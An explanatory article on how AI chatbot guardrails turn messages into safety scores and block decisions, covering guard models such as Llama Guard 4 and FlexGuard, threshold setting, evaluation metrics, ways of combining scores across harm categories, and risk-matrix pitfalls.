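# The limits of a single safety score in AI guardrails

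## How a guardrail turns a message into a score and a decision

A guardrail is a check, placed before or after an AI model, that can block, flag or pass a message. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one word or word-piece at a time. Developers train the model to refuse requests for, say, a bomb recipe. Because that training sometimes fails, companies that run chatbots use guardrails as a separate safeguard.

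Most guardrails of this sort rely on a guard model, a language model or classifier trained to score messages. Its output is usually reduced to a single risk score, where higher means riskier, and the guardrail acts when the score reaches a set threshold. This method is fast, takes little compute and is easy to adjust. It also discards information, since you can't tell from a score of 0.7 what kind of harm is at issue or how bad it would be. How much that loss matters depends on how the score is produced and how the operator uses it.

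### One message, from input to action

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How can I track my ex-girlfriend's phone without her noticing?" An input guard reads the message before the chatbot does. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for one such guard, Llama Guard 4. The template wraps the message in an instruction to check for unsafe content and a list of fourteen hazard categories. The guard must then write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of its answer and the codes of any violated categories on the second. Software around the guard model converts the answer into a score. If the score is 0.70 and the threshold is 0.50, the guardrail blocks the message and the user sees a refusal.

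*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guardrails against "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It describes the whole guardrail as a function that takes the user's prompt, the chatbot's response or some internal feature of the chatbot as it runs, and returns either "allow" or "block".

The outcome depends on whether the guard checks the user's message or the chatbot's reply. An input guard stops the phone question. An output guard waits for the reply, and if the chatbot answers that secret tracking may be stalking and suggests a safer course, the reply can go through. Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* model card describes this trade-off and adds that, in some internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did but also raised the refusal rate more. Output checks can also delay the reply because, as Artificial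 Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes, the system may have to hold back text until the check is complete.

Blocking a request is only one possible action. OpenAI's developer documentation also lists sending it for review and intervening with the accounts that submit flagged content.

### Where the number comes from

Llama Guard 4 writes a word, so where does 0.70 come from? Before a language model writes a word, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word it could write next. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, take the logits of the two possible verdicts, ignore all other words, and compute

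p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

where z_unsafe and z_safe are the logits of "unsafe" and "safe". Only the gap between them matters. If z_unsafe is 2.10 and z_safe is 1.25, the gap is 0.85 and p comes to 0.70. A gap of zero gives 0.50, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

A linear probe gets its number without waiting for any word at all. While a language model processes a message, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, the internal state h. The probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

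s = w·h + b

Developers fit the weights w and the constant b on messages with known labels, so that harmful messages get high values of s and harmless ones get low values. With a toy state of three numbers, h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), weights w = (1.0, 0.4, 0.6) and b = −0.45, the sum s is 0.85. The logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) turns that into 0.70, the same value as before. The two methods are similar because each logit in a standard language model is itself a weighted sum of the final internal state. The gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits is therefore a kind of linear probe, whose weights came from training the guard model. A separate probe needs less computation because it can read the state that the chatbot has already computed, without running a second model.

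Some guardrails rate how severe the harm in a message is. Someone writes a rubric that describes mild, moderate and extreme cases, and a model learns to place each message on that scale. FlexGuard, a guard model built by Ding and colleagues, does this with scores from 0 to 100.

These numbers measure different things, though they look alike on a dashboard. The token probability and the probe estimate how likely a message is to break the rules, while the severity rating estimates how bad the message is. A schoolyard insult may clearly break a harassment rule and get a probability of 0.99, though the harm is small. A vague question about growing bacteria might get 0.10, though the harm in the worst case would be enormous. A guard model trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels has not been directly trained to tell likelihood from severity, and Ding and colleagues note that most public moderation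 datasets contain only such labels and category tags.

### Several kinds of harm, one number

Some guard models score each kind of harm separately. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's free moderation model returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for every category, plus one overall flag. The operator still has to pass or block the message, so the category results must be combined into one decision at some point.

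The simplest way to combine category scores into one is to take the maximum. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI moderation* describes software that uses the highest category score as the overall score and fails a message if that score exceeds the threshold or if OpenAI itself flags the message. The other obvious rule is a weighted sum, R = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …, where each weight a sets how much a category counts. The choice of rule can change which of two messages scores higher. Suppose one message scores 0.6 for violence and 0 for harassment and self-harm, and another scores 0.3 for all three. The first scores higher under the maximum (0.6 to 0.3), but the second scores higher under a sum with equal weights of 1 (0.9 to 0.6).

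Llama Guard 4 merges the hazard categories inside the model, giving one verdict for the whole list and then naming the violated categories. An operator can also set a separate limit for a category. The sample code in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, for example, refuses if OpenAI's overall flag is set or the violence score exceeds 0.5. Separate limits delay the merging, but the user still gets either an answer or a refusal.

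The merging can happen even earlier, in the data that researchers use to grade guard models. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, took most of their test messages from a collection with automatic toxicity scores. They labelled a message unsafe if the highest of seven such scores exceeded 0.5.

### What current guard models return

Guard models from 2025 and 2026 do the same job but differ in their output. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of models from Alibaba with three verdicts instead of two, including a variant that checks a response token by token as the chatbot writes it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that reads the developer's policy together with the message and reasons about both before giving a conclusion. The developer chooses the form of that conclusion, and OpenAI's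 *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* has templates for a bare 0 or 1, a category label and a short rationale. NVIDIA released its latest guard model in June 2026. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) lists reasoning and custom policies among the additions, and NVIDIA's *nemotron-3.5-content-safety* reference page gives the output format.

| Guard model | Developer and year | What it returns |
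|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, 2025 | "safe" or "unsafe", then the violated categories |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025 | "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", a category and, for responses, whether the chatbot refused |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, 2025 | a label in the format the developer asks for, with its reasoning |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA, 2026 | "safe" or "unsafe" for the user's message and, optionally, for the response, plus optional categories |
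| omni-moderation | OpenAI, 2024, still in service | an overall flag, a flag per category and a score per category |

Only omni-moderation returns numbers by default. The others return words, so an operator who wants a score has to run the model and read the logits, which is possible because the developers publish the weights. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists fourteen guard models. Only OpenAI's gives an explanation, and three accept custom risk categories.

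Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", is closer to a measure of doubt than of harm, although the Qwen Team calls it a severity level. To label the training data, the team trained pairs of models, one inclined to flag messages and the other inclined to pass them, and marked a message as controversial when the two disagreed.

### How to tell whether a score is any good

Ten invented messages are enough to show the usual measures.

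| Message | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how to make a nerve agent | 0.95 | harmful |
| Wants a fake bank e-mail to steal passwords | 0.90 | harmful |
| Asks how to kill a frozen computer process | 0.80 | harmless |
| Wants to track an ex-girlfriend's phone in secret | 0.70 | harmful |
| Asks which cleaning products not to mix | 0.40 | harmless |
| Wants a bedtime story that contains a napalm recipe | 0.30 | harmful |
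| Wants the plot of a crime novel | 0.20 | harmless |
| Asks about the dose on a painkiller packet | 0.15 | harmless |
| Wants a menu translated | 0.10 | harmless |
| Asks for a bread recipe | 0.05 | harmless |

At a threshold of 0.50, the guardrail flags the four highest-scoring messages. It catches three of the four harmful messages, so its true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is 75%. It also flags one of the six harmless ones, a false-positive rate (FPR) of about 17%. This pair of rates is the operating point. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the napalm story but also flags the harmless question about cleaning products, so TPR rises to 100% and FPR to 33%. Raising it to 0.85 removes the false alarm but misses the phone-tracking message, so FPR drops to zero and TPR to 50%.

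AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank messages, without depending on any one threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message. The harmful message scores higher in 21 of them, so AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875.

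Calibration, a separate property, is how closely scores read as probabilities match observed frequencies. The top four messages have an average score of 0.84, and 75% of them are harmful; the bottom six average 0.20, and 17% are harmful. That's decent agreement, though ten messages are too few to establish calibration. If every score were halved, the ranking and AUROC would stay the same, but the top four would average 0.42 with 75% of them still harmful, and a threshold left at 0.50 would flag nothing. A high AUROC therefore doesn't justify reading 0.8 as "80% likely". Descriptions of OpenAI's category scores conflict on this point. Mozilla.ai's page calls them calibrated, while a forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, repeats a warning that they are not probabilities. The post is weak evidence about the current model, but an operator who needs probabilities would do well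 to check the scores against labelled messages.

A small decision about how to count a verdict can greatly change a real guardrail's operating point. Harsh and colleagues had to count Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict as either safe or unsafe. Counting it as unsafe instead of safe raised recall from 46.75% to 83.97% and moved the model from tenth place to first among fourteen. Harsh and colleagues treat recall as the most important measure, but their figures also imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 7% to about 46%. Some of those false positives may be disputes over labels, since every harmless message in the test got its label from automatic toxicity scores.

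### Setting the threshold

An operator who can tolerate a certain FPR can set the threshold from harmless messages alone. The operator scores a sample of them and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. For an FPR of 1% on 10,000 messages, the threshold is the 100th-highest score, because exactly 100 messages then score at or above it (barring ties). This is the 99th percentile of the harmless scores. More generally, for an FPR of α, the threshold is their (1 − α) quantile. The threshold also determines the TPR, which the operator has to measure separately on harmful messages.

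Sample size matters a lot because only the highest scores determine the threshold. With 10,000 messages, the actual false positive rate will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%. With 500, the fifth-highest score sets the threshold, and the actual rate could easily be from 0.3% to 2%. Both ranges assume that live traffic resembles the sample.

Ding and colleagues set thresholds differently when they have labelled examples of both harmful and harmless messages. They try the possible values and keep the one with the best F1, an average of recall and precision that is low if either is low. Precision is the share of flags that are right. This gives a sensible balance on the test set, but precision depends on the share of messages that are harmful, which is about half in their benchmark and rarely that high in ordinary traffic.

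### When harm is rare

If a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, a guardrail with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% catches 900 harmful messages and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless messages, which is 9,990. Despite the high TPR and low FPR, only 900 of the 10,890 flagged messages, or about 8%, are harmful.

The share of flags that are right depends on the mix of messages as well as on the guard model. On a test set like that of Harsh and colleagues, where 54.7% of messages are unsafe, the same TPR and FPR would make 99% of flags right. To make half of the flags right on the million messages, the operator would need an FPR of about 0.09%, less than a tenth of the original, with no loss of TPR. Whether it is tolerable for only 8% of flags to be right depends on what follows a flag. A needless refusal annoys a user, who may have to rephrase the question.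 An automatic account ban would punish users for eleven harmless messages for every harmful one.

Published operating points can be much worse than the one in this example. Meta reports a recall of 69% and an FPR of 11% for Llama Guard 4 on its own test set, for English text with output filtering. Applied to the same million messages, those rates would give 690 correct flags and 109,890 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The share of correct flags is probably higher in real use, because harmless items in a safety test tend to be harder to classify than ordinary messages. An operator can find out how much higher only by scoring the service's own traffic.

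## When one number is enough and when it cannot be

A single number is enough when a guardrail can only block a message or let it through, and the operator can quantify how bad wrong blocks and missed harms are. Problems arise when operators who share a score disagree about how bad these errors are, or when the guardrail has more than two possible actions.

### Why one number can be enough

Let y stand for the type of harm that a message x carries. "No harm" counts as one of the types, and a message that carries two harms at once gets a type of its own. P(y|x) is the probability of type y for that message. To get the expected cost of allowing the message, take the cost of allowing each type, multiply it by the type's probability and add up the results. The expected cost of blocking works the same way. Blocking is the cheaper action exactly when

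D(x) = Σ P(y|x) · [cost of allowing y − cost of blocking y] > 0

where the sum runs over all types y. D(x) is a single number. Two messages with the same D(x) may carry quite different harms, but the best action is the same for both, so the guardrail can discard everything else about them without making this decision any worse.

Suppose a message M has a 0.30 probability of containing self-harm content, a 0.02 probability of helping a cyberattack, and a 0.68 probability of being harmless. If the loss is 10 for letting self-harm content through, 1 for letting cyberattack help through, 1 for blocking a harmless message, and 0 for a correct decision, then D(M) = 0.30 × 10 + 0.02 × 1 − 0.68 × 1 = 2.34, and the guardrail should block M.

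The formula is simpler if every harm causes the same loss h. If b is the loss from a wrong block and p is the total probability of harm, blocking is best when p·h exceeds (1 − p)·b, or equivalently when p exceeds b/(b + h). For h = 10 and b = 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. When all harms cause the same loss, the probability of "unsafe" from a guard model's logits is enough to decide whether to block, provided that it is calibrated.

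All this assumes that someone can measure different kinds of harm on one scale. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a page of guidance for safety engineers, states this assumption explicitly. It advises that one table can cover injury, environmental damage, financial loss and reputational damage if they can all be expressed in common terms such as money.

Many operators can't name their costs but do know what false-positive rate they can live with. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, covers their case. Among all rules that keep the FPR within a given limit, the highest TPR comes from ranking messages by the likelihood ratio

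P(x|harmful) / P(x|harmless)

and blocking from the top until the limit is reached. The limit works like a budget. Blocking a particular message uses up budget in proportion to how often that message turns up in harmless traffic, and it buys TPR in proportion to how often it turns up in harmful traffic, so the operator should spend first where the return is highest. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio equals the odds p/(1 − p) times a constant. Ranking by the ratio is therefore the same as ranking by p, and one well-estimated probability gives the best available operating point at every FPR.

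However, the lemma treats "harmful" as one group, when it is a mixture of self-harm, fraud, cyberattacks and other harms. The likelihood ratio depends on the proportions in that mixture. The ranking of a guard model trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels therefore reflects the proportions in its training data, even if the operator would have chosen different ones.

Separate targets for separate harms don't by themselves require a second number. Suppose an operator wants to catch 95% of self-harm messages and 80% of cyberattack messages with as few false alarms as possible. By a more general form of the lemma, the best rule still blocks a message when a single weighted sum of its harm probabilities, divided by its probability of no harm, exceeds a threshold. The weights depend on the targets and the traffic, so one score is enough as long as neither changes.

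### Two policies that cannot share a score

Another message, N, has probabilities of 0.05 for self-harm, 0.20 for a cyberattack and 0.75 for no harm. Two companies use the same guard model. One runs a homework app for teenagers and assigns a loss of 10 to self-harm and 1 to a cyberattack, as above. The other runs a coding assistant and assigns a loss of 1 to self-harm and 10 to a cyberattack. Both assign a loss of 1 to a wrong block.

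| Message | D for the homework app | D for the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| M (self-harm 0.30, cyberattack 0.02) | 2.34, block | −0.18, allow |
| N (self-harm 0.05, cyberattack 0.20) | −0.05, allow | 1.30, block |

If the guard model returns only one risk score and each company sets its own threshold, the homework app needs M to score higher than N, so that a threshold fits between them. The coding assistant needs N to score higher than M. No single score can meet both requirements, however accurate the guard model is and however much data went into it. For example, if the score were the probability of harm, M would get 0.32 and N would get 0.25, so the homework app would have a usable threshold but the coding assistant would not.

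Raising the threshold on a score can only remove messages from the blocked set, so the blocked set at a higher threshold always lies inside the blocked set at a lower one. Neither {M} nor {N} lies inside the other, so the two policies can't share a score. Conversely, any group of policies with nested blocked sets can share a score. Each message's score is the number of policies in the group that block it, and thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on recover each policy in turn.

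Operators can share one score and set different thresholds if they agree on how bad the harms are relative to each other, but not if they disagree about that. With the homework app's harm weights, blocking is best when (10 × self-harm + 1 × cyberattack) / no harm exceeds b, the penalty for a wrong block. That ratio is 4.4 for M and 0.93 for N. An operator with b = 0.5 therefore blocks both messages, one with b = 1 blocks only M, and one with b = 5 blocks neither.

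Each company could compute its own D from the category probabilities. The loss happens only when somebody upstream merges the categories before the costs are known. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which grades whole AI models rather than messages, delays merging for a similar reason. It stores a safety score s and a capability measure c, and computes s^(1−w) · (100 − c)^w only after the user sets the weight w. A model with s = 90 and c = 60 scores higher than one with s = 60 and c = 20 if w is 0 (90 to 60), but lower if w is 1 (40 to 80).

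### Goals that no weighting can express

Every policy so far has been a set of weights, but some goals are not. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, have argued for years over whether one number can express such goals. In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising a single numerical reward is enough to produce intelligence, and held that this number could represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted combinations leave out some reasonable choices.

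One gap concerns compromises. Imagine three guardrail settings, rated out of ten for protection against self-harm and against cyberattacks: A gets (10, 0), B gets (0, 10) and C gets (4, 4). Whatever weights the operator picks, as long as they add up to 1, either A or B scores at least 5 and C scores 4. C never wins, yet an operator who insists on at least 3 for both harms has to choose it. (The operator could switch between A and B at random and average 5 on both, but at any given moment the service would have no protection at all against one of the harms.)

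The other gap is strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, in which one goal always comes first and another only breaks ties. Someone might refuse to accept any increase in bioweapons risk, however small, in return for fewer false alarms. With a weighted sum, a large enough reduction in false alarms always outweighs a small enough increase in risk. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that no single number can represent such an ordering. That is true of continuous quantities, but a single number can do it on a finite scale. If both quantities run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, then 1,000 times the first plus the second ranks every combination correctly. The result works for sorting, but it no longer measures an amount of risk that can sensibly be averaged.

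The practical arguments for separate objectives may matter more for guardrails. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can adjust when priorities change, and its overseers can see which trade-off led to a bad decision. If the agent has only a single reward, they can say only that it maximised that reward.

Silver and colleagues had argued that a method for the general problem also solves the special cases, while specialised methods don't generalise. Vamplew and colleagues turn this around: a single reward is the special case of a list of rewards with one entry. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, take a less partisan approach to an older version of the claim and ask what preferences must be like for it to hold. The classical answer, from utility theory, is four conditions:

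- *Completeness*: any two options are comparable, even if only as equally good.
- *Transitivity*: preferences don't run in circles.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third option into both sides of a choice doesn't reverse it.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can be written as the expected value of one number. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, on how preferences behave over time, that lets an agent collect this number step by step as reward. Giving one goal strict priority over another violates continuity, one of the four axioms, so the expected value of a single number cannot represent that preference. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that this approach requires treating all goals as comparable and measurable in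 common units.

One number can represent many goals, according to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025). A fixed function can combine several drives, and weights that vary with circumstances can be included in the description of those circumstances. Requirements are harder to represent this way. Suppose a company allows at most one seriously harmful reply in 1,000 and wants the most helpful chatbot within that limit. Chatbot A is very helpful but gives two harmful replies in 1,000, while chatbot B is less helpful and averages 0.5. The company picks B. Now suppose a system that refuses everything handles half the traffic, and the chosen chatbot handles the rest. With A, the overall rate is now one in 1,000, which is within the limit, so the company picks A. Making the same change to both options reversed the choice, so the requirement violates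 independence.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that one reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several objectives only if the ranking comes from a linear weighting of those objectives. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes rankings based on strict priorities, requirements or the worst-served objective. The theorem is about rankings of all possible policies. They also show that some reward can pick out a single fixed policy, at least when the policy involves no chance or memory. They consider the ranking more important because learning programs seldom find the best policy and have to choose among imperfect ones.

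These results about reward don't carry over directly to risk scores, because a reward ranks ways of behaving and a risk score ranks messages. An operator with an FPR limit has a goal of the requirement type, which no single reward can express. But by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on one score can achieve that goal as well as any other method. The results apply more directly to choosing between guardrails. For example, a ranking by average recall across categories can't capture the requirement that no category fall below 80%.

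### What a third action changes

Suppose the guardrail can allow a message, attach a warning to the answer, or hold the message for a human reviewer. One message has a 0.9 probability of a mild harm with severity 1. Another has a 0.001 probability of a grave harm with severity 900. The expected harm is 0.9 for both. On the same scale, a warning adds 0.05 in annoyance and prevents nine-tenths of the mild harm but none of the grave harm. A review adds a burden of 0.30 and prevents either harm.

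| Action | Expected cost, likely mild harm | Expected cost, unlikely grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Warn | 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14 | 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95 |
| Review | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The best choice is a warning for the message with likely mild harm and a review for the one with unlikely grave harm, which gives a total loss of 0.44. A guardrail that receives only the figure 0.9 has to treat both messages alike, and its best option is to review both, which gives a total loss of 0.60. If it could only allow or review messages, that figure would be enough, because review would be the right choice for both.

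A single score is enough to choose among several actions when there is only one kind of harm and it always causes the same loss. The expected loss of each action is then a straight line in the probability p of that harm. The action with the lowest line changes only at fixed values of p, so a few thresholds on p assign every message to its best action. One number is not enough when the actions work differently on different harms, as the warning does here. A choice among k actions can require k − 1 separate differences in expected loss. Numbering the actions 1, 2 and 3 and calling that number the score doesn't remove this requirement, because the best action must already be known to compute the score.

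Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, made a similar complaint about risk analysis for nuclear power and other hazards. They reject the formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They instead define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage, and use it to draw a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of damage. If there are several kinds of damage, such as deaths and lost property, the curve becomes a surface. They accept that a utility function can reduce all this to one number, but with "a great loss of information". They also hold that nobody can judge a risk acceptable without considering the available options and their costs and benefits. That fits the argument for D(x), where the lost information isn't needed to choose between the two options.

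Weather services have more than two options, and some use more than one number to choose among them. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, describe a scheme for heavy rain with four outcomes, from no warning to a red warning. The forecaster gives separate probabilities that a day's rain will exceed 100 mm, 150 mm and 200 mm. A table converts each probability into a warning level, and the highest level applies.

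### Maximum, sum and noisy-OR

Besides the maximum and the weighted sum, a guardrail can combine its category scores with the noisy-OR,

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

which is the probability that at least one harm is present if the harms are independent of each other. Three messages are enough to set the rules against one another. The last of them gets a faint score in every one of Llama Guard 4's fourteen categories.

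| Category scores | Maximum | Sum (all weights 1) | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 in one category | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 in each of two | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 in each of fourteen | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

Each rule puts the three messages in a different order. The true probability of at least one harm can't be lower than the maximum or higher than the sum. It equals the maximum if the less likely harms occur only alongside the most likely one, and the sum if no two harms ever occur together. For the last message, it could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.70, and the fourteen scores alone aren't enough to determine its value.

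The maximum doesn't show how smaller risks add up. Taggart and Wilke give an example with a 10% threshold for a warning. A forecast of 9% for moderate, 9% for severe and 9% for extreme weather triggers no warning, while a forecast of 11% for moderate weather and zero for the rest triggers a yellow one. Yet the chance of at least moderate weather is 27% in the first case and 11% in the second. They propose using the probability of "moderate or worse", then "severe or worse", and so on. A guardrail could do the same with degrees of one harm, but not across different harms such as self-harm and cyberattacks, which aren't degrees of the same thing.

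Taking the maximum works even when ratings show only which harms are worse, not by how much. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) rates health advice from 0 to 5 in several categories, with "stop your insulin" at 5 and a suggestion to try a saline rinse at 1. It uses the worst category's rating as the overall risk because ratings on such a scale can't meaningfully be added. Five suggestions to try a saline rinse are not as bad as one instruction to stop insulin. To allow for harms that compound, it also reports a second number, the count of categories present.

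The weighted sum is the rule that fits the cost argument. If harms add up when they occur together, summing each category's probability times its cost gives the expected harm, whether or not the categories are correlated. But the inputs have to be real probabilities, and the sum counts a harm twice if two categories describe the same thing. It can also give a likely mild harm and an unlikely grave one the same score, which is a problem when the guardrail has three actions to choose from, though not when it has two.

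Noisy-OR treats category scores as independent, so it can count the same evidence more than once. In a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, the word "kill" alone might raise the scores for violence, weapons and self-harm. In its plain form, the formula also doesn't account for severity, so a probable insult counts for more than a possible nerve agent.

Some recent scores multiply their factors instead. *SciHazard* (2026) grades a chatbot's answers to dangerous scientific questions as H · R · (E + N)/8. H is the hazard of the question from 1 to 5, and R is 0 if the chatbot refuses and 1 if it answers. E rates how usable the answer is and N rates how much it adds to what is already known, each from 1 to 4. Multiplying by R makes sense because a refusal should bring the score to zero. Multiplying by H, however, creates ties: the least useful answer to a question of the highest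 hazard (H = 5, E = 1, N = 1) scores 1.25, and so does a fairly usable answer to a question of low hazard (H = 2, E = 3, N = 2).

### When the inputs are only bands

Risk managers have long combined likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, which sorts each into bands such as low and high and assigns a colour or rank to every combination. A guardrail does much the same if it combines a verdict of "unlikely" or "likely" with a severity level. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, shows mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and Cox finds that they can be "worse than useless" where more frequent hazards tend to be less severe.

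A matrix with two bands on each side is enough to produce the effect. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, that "high" starts at 0.5, that risk is the product of the two, and that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.10 then has a frequency of 0.65, which puts it in a "medium" cell (low severity, high frequency) with a risk of 0.065. A hazard with a severity and frequency of 0.375 is in the "low" cell, but its risk is 0.14. With these numbers, every hazard in a "medium" cell is a smaller risk than every hazard in the "low" one.

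Messages to chatbots may well follow this pattern, with many obvious insults and few vague questions about pathogens. But the bands cause the error, because a guardrail that multiplied exact probabilities by exact severities would rank these hazards correctly by expected harm.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested for this fault in practice, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), which is the condition under which Cox's argument applies. The "low" band contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix put no real infection in a higher band than one with a greater risk. Such errors appeared only when Vatanpour and colleagues added points generated from a curve fitted to the real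 data. Two of these points were rated "medium" with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated "low". This is mild support for Cox, because the errors depend on generated points and twelve infections are a small sample.

Careless design adds further errors. JPT's *Risk management*, an article on the petroleum industry, reports that most of the papers reviewed had inconsistently coloured risk matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

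Most defenders of the matrix don't claim its ratings are accurate. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, values it for the discussion it starts, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep it, as long as it informs decisions rather than driving them. An automatic guardrail can't meet that condition, because its score triggers a block without any discussion.

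## Attempts to measure harm on one scale

FlexGuard, a guard model that appeared in February 2026, is the strongest recent attempt to put every kind of harm on one scale. It rates severity from 0 to 100, whether the harm is violence, fraud or a leaked home address, and each operator picks a threshold to suit its own rules.

### How FlexGuard gets its scores

The scale has five bands, each 20 points wide: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. A written rubric describes what belongs in each band for seven risk categories, namely violence (including self-harm), illegal activity, sexual content, privacy, discrimination, misinformation and jailbreaks. A message starts with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 points, depending on its band, and gains a few more if, for example, the harmful theme takes up at least half of the text.

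In an example from Ding and colleagues, a chatbot answers a question about causing pain with a list of torture methods. FlexGuard starts at 80, then adds 8 for concentrated violence, 3 for describing several methods and 3 because the whole answer is on that theme, for a total of 94. But 80 isn't one of the rubric's starting values. The correct value for the top band is 90, which would have given an off-scale score of 104. The arithmetic is better read as a rough justification for the score than as a measurement.

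To get severity ratings for training, Ding and colleagues had a large language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, act as a judge. It read the rubric and scored messages from two public datasets that already had "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Where the judge's score r′ conflicted with the existing label, they trusted the label, and they rescaled all the scores to match:

r = 0.4·r′ if the label is "safe", and r = 40 + 0.6·r′ if it is "unsafe"

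A raw score of 70 therefore becomes 28 for a message labelled safe and 82 for one labelled unsafe. The label always outweighs the raw score, so a raw 10 labelled unsafe becomes 46, while a raw 90 labelled safe becomes 36. Ding and colleagues call this step calibration, but it doesn't turn the score into a probability.

FlexGuard first learned to imitate the judge's explanations and scores. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for the right category or −1 for a wrong one, plus

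2 − 4·|predicted score − target score| / E

where E is the largest error possible for that target. If the target is 80, E is also 80, so a prediction of 80 earns 2, a prediction of 60 earns 1 and a prediction of 0 earns −2. Near misses get partial credit, which a plain "safe" or "unsafe" label can't give.

### Testing at three levels of strictness

To test FlexGuard, Ding and colleagues built FlexBench, a set of 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 chatbot responses. A language model proposed a category and a severity tier for each item, and human annotators checked and corrected them. Half of the items are benign, and the rest are split equally among the other four tiers. At the strict level, a guardrail should block everything above benign. At the moderate level, it should also allow low-severity items, and at the loose level, it should block only high and extreme ones.

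Existing guard models did much worse at some levels than at others, even with a separate threshold for each level. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell by 19.2% between its best and worst levels. Ding and colleagues report a drop of 15.7% for BingoGuard, a guard model that returns severity levels, although the scores in their table give 16.5%. FlexGuard's F1 fell by only 6.8%.

| Model | F1 on prompts (strict / moderate / loose) | F1 on responses (strict / moderate / loose) |
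|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard | 84.0 / 83.1 / 78.3 | 75.8 / 82.7 / 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 / 75.2 / 67.1 | 69.2 / 81.2 / 79.5 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 / 72.5 / 68.3 | 74.8 / 78.4 / 76.6 |
| GPT-5, given the rules for each level | 71.0 / 77.6 / 71.3 | 74.1 / 81.3 / 76.9 |

FlexGuard has the best average on both prompts and responses, but its F1 on responses varies more than BingoGuard's (8.3% versus 4.5%).

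Part of the drop on prompts occurs because F1 depends on the share of items that count as unsafe, which falls from half at the strict level to a quarter at the loose level. If a guard had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% at both levels, its F1 would still fall from 80 to 66.7, a drop of 16.7%. FlexGuard's F1 fell much less with the same change in share, so the comparison still favours it.

Some of the rival scores, however, are exactly what a guard would get by flagging every item, which is an F1 of 66.67 at the strict level and 54.55 at the moderate level. Llama Guard 3 scores 66.67 at the strict level on both prompts and responses, and WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, scores 54.55 at the moderate level on responses. WildGuard's ordinary verdicts, which use no tuned threshold, score 77.54 on the same items. The tuning probably produced thresholds that flag everything,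 which makes these two models poor benchmarks for FlexGuard.

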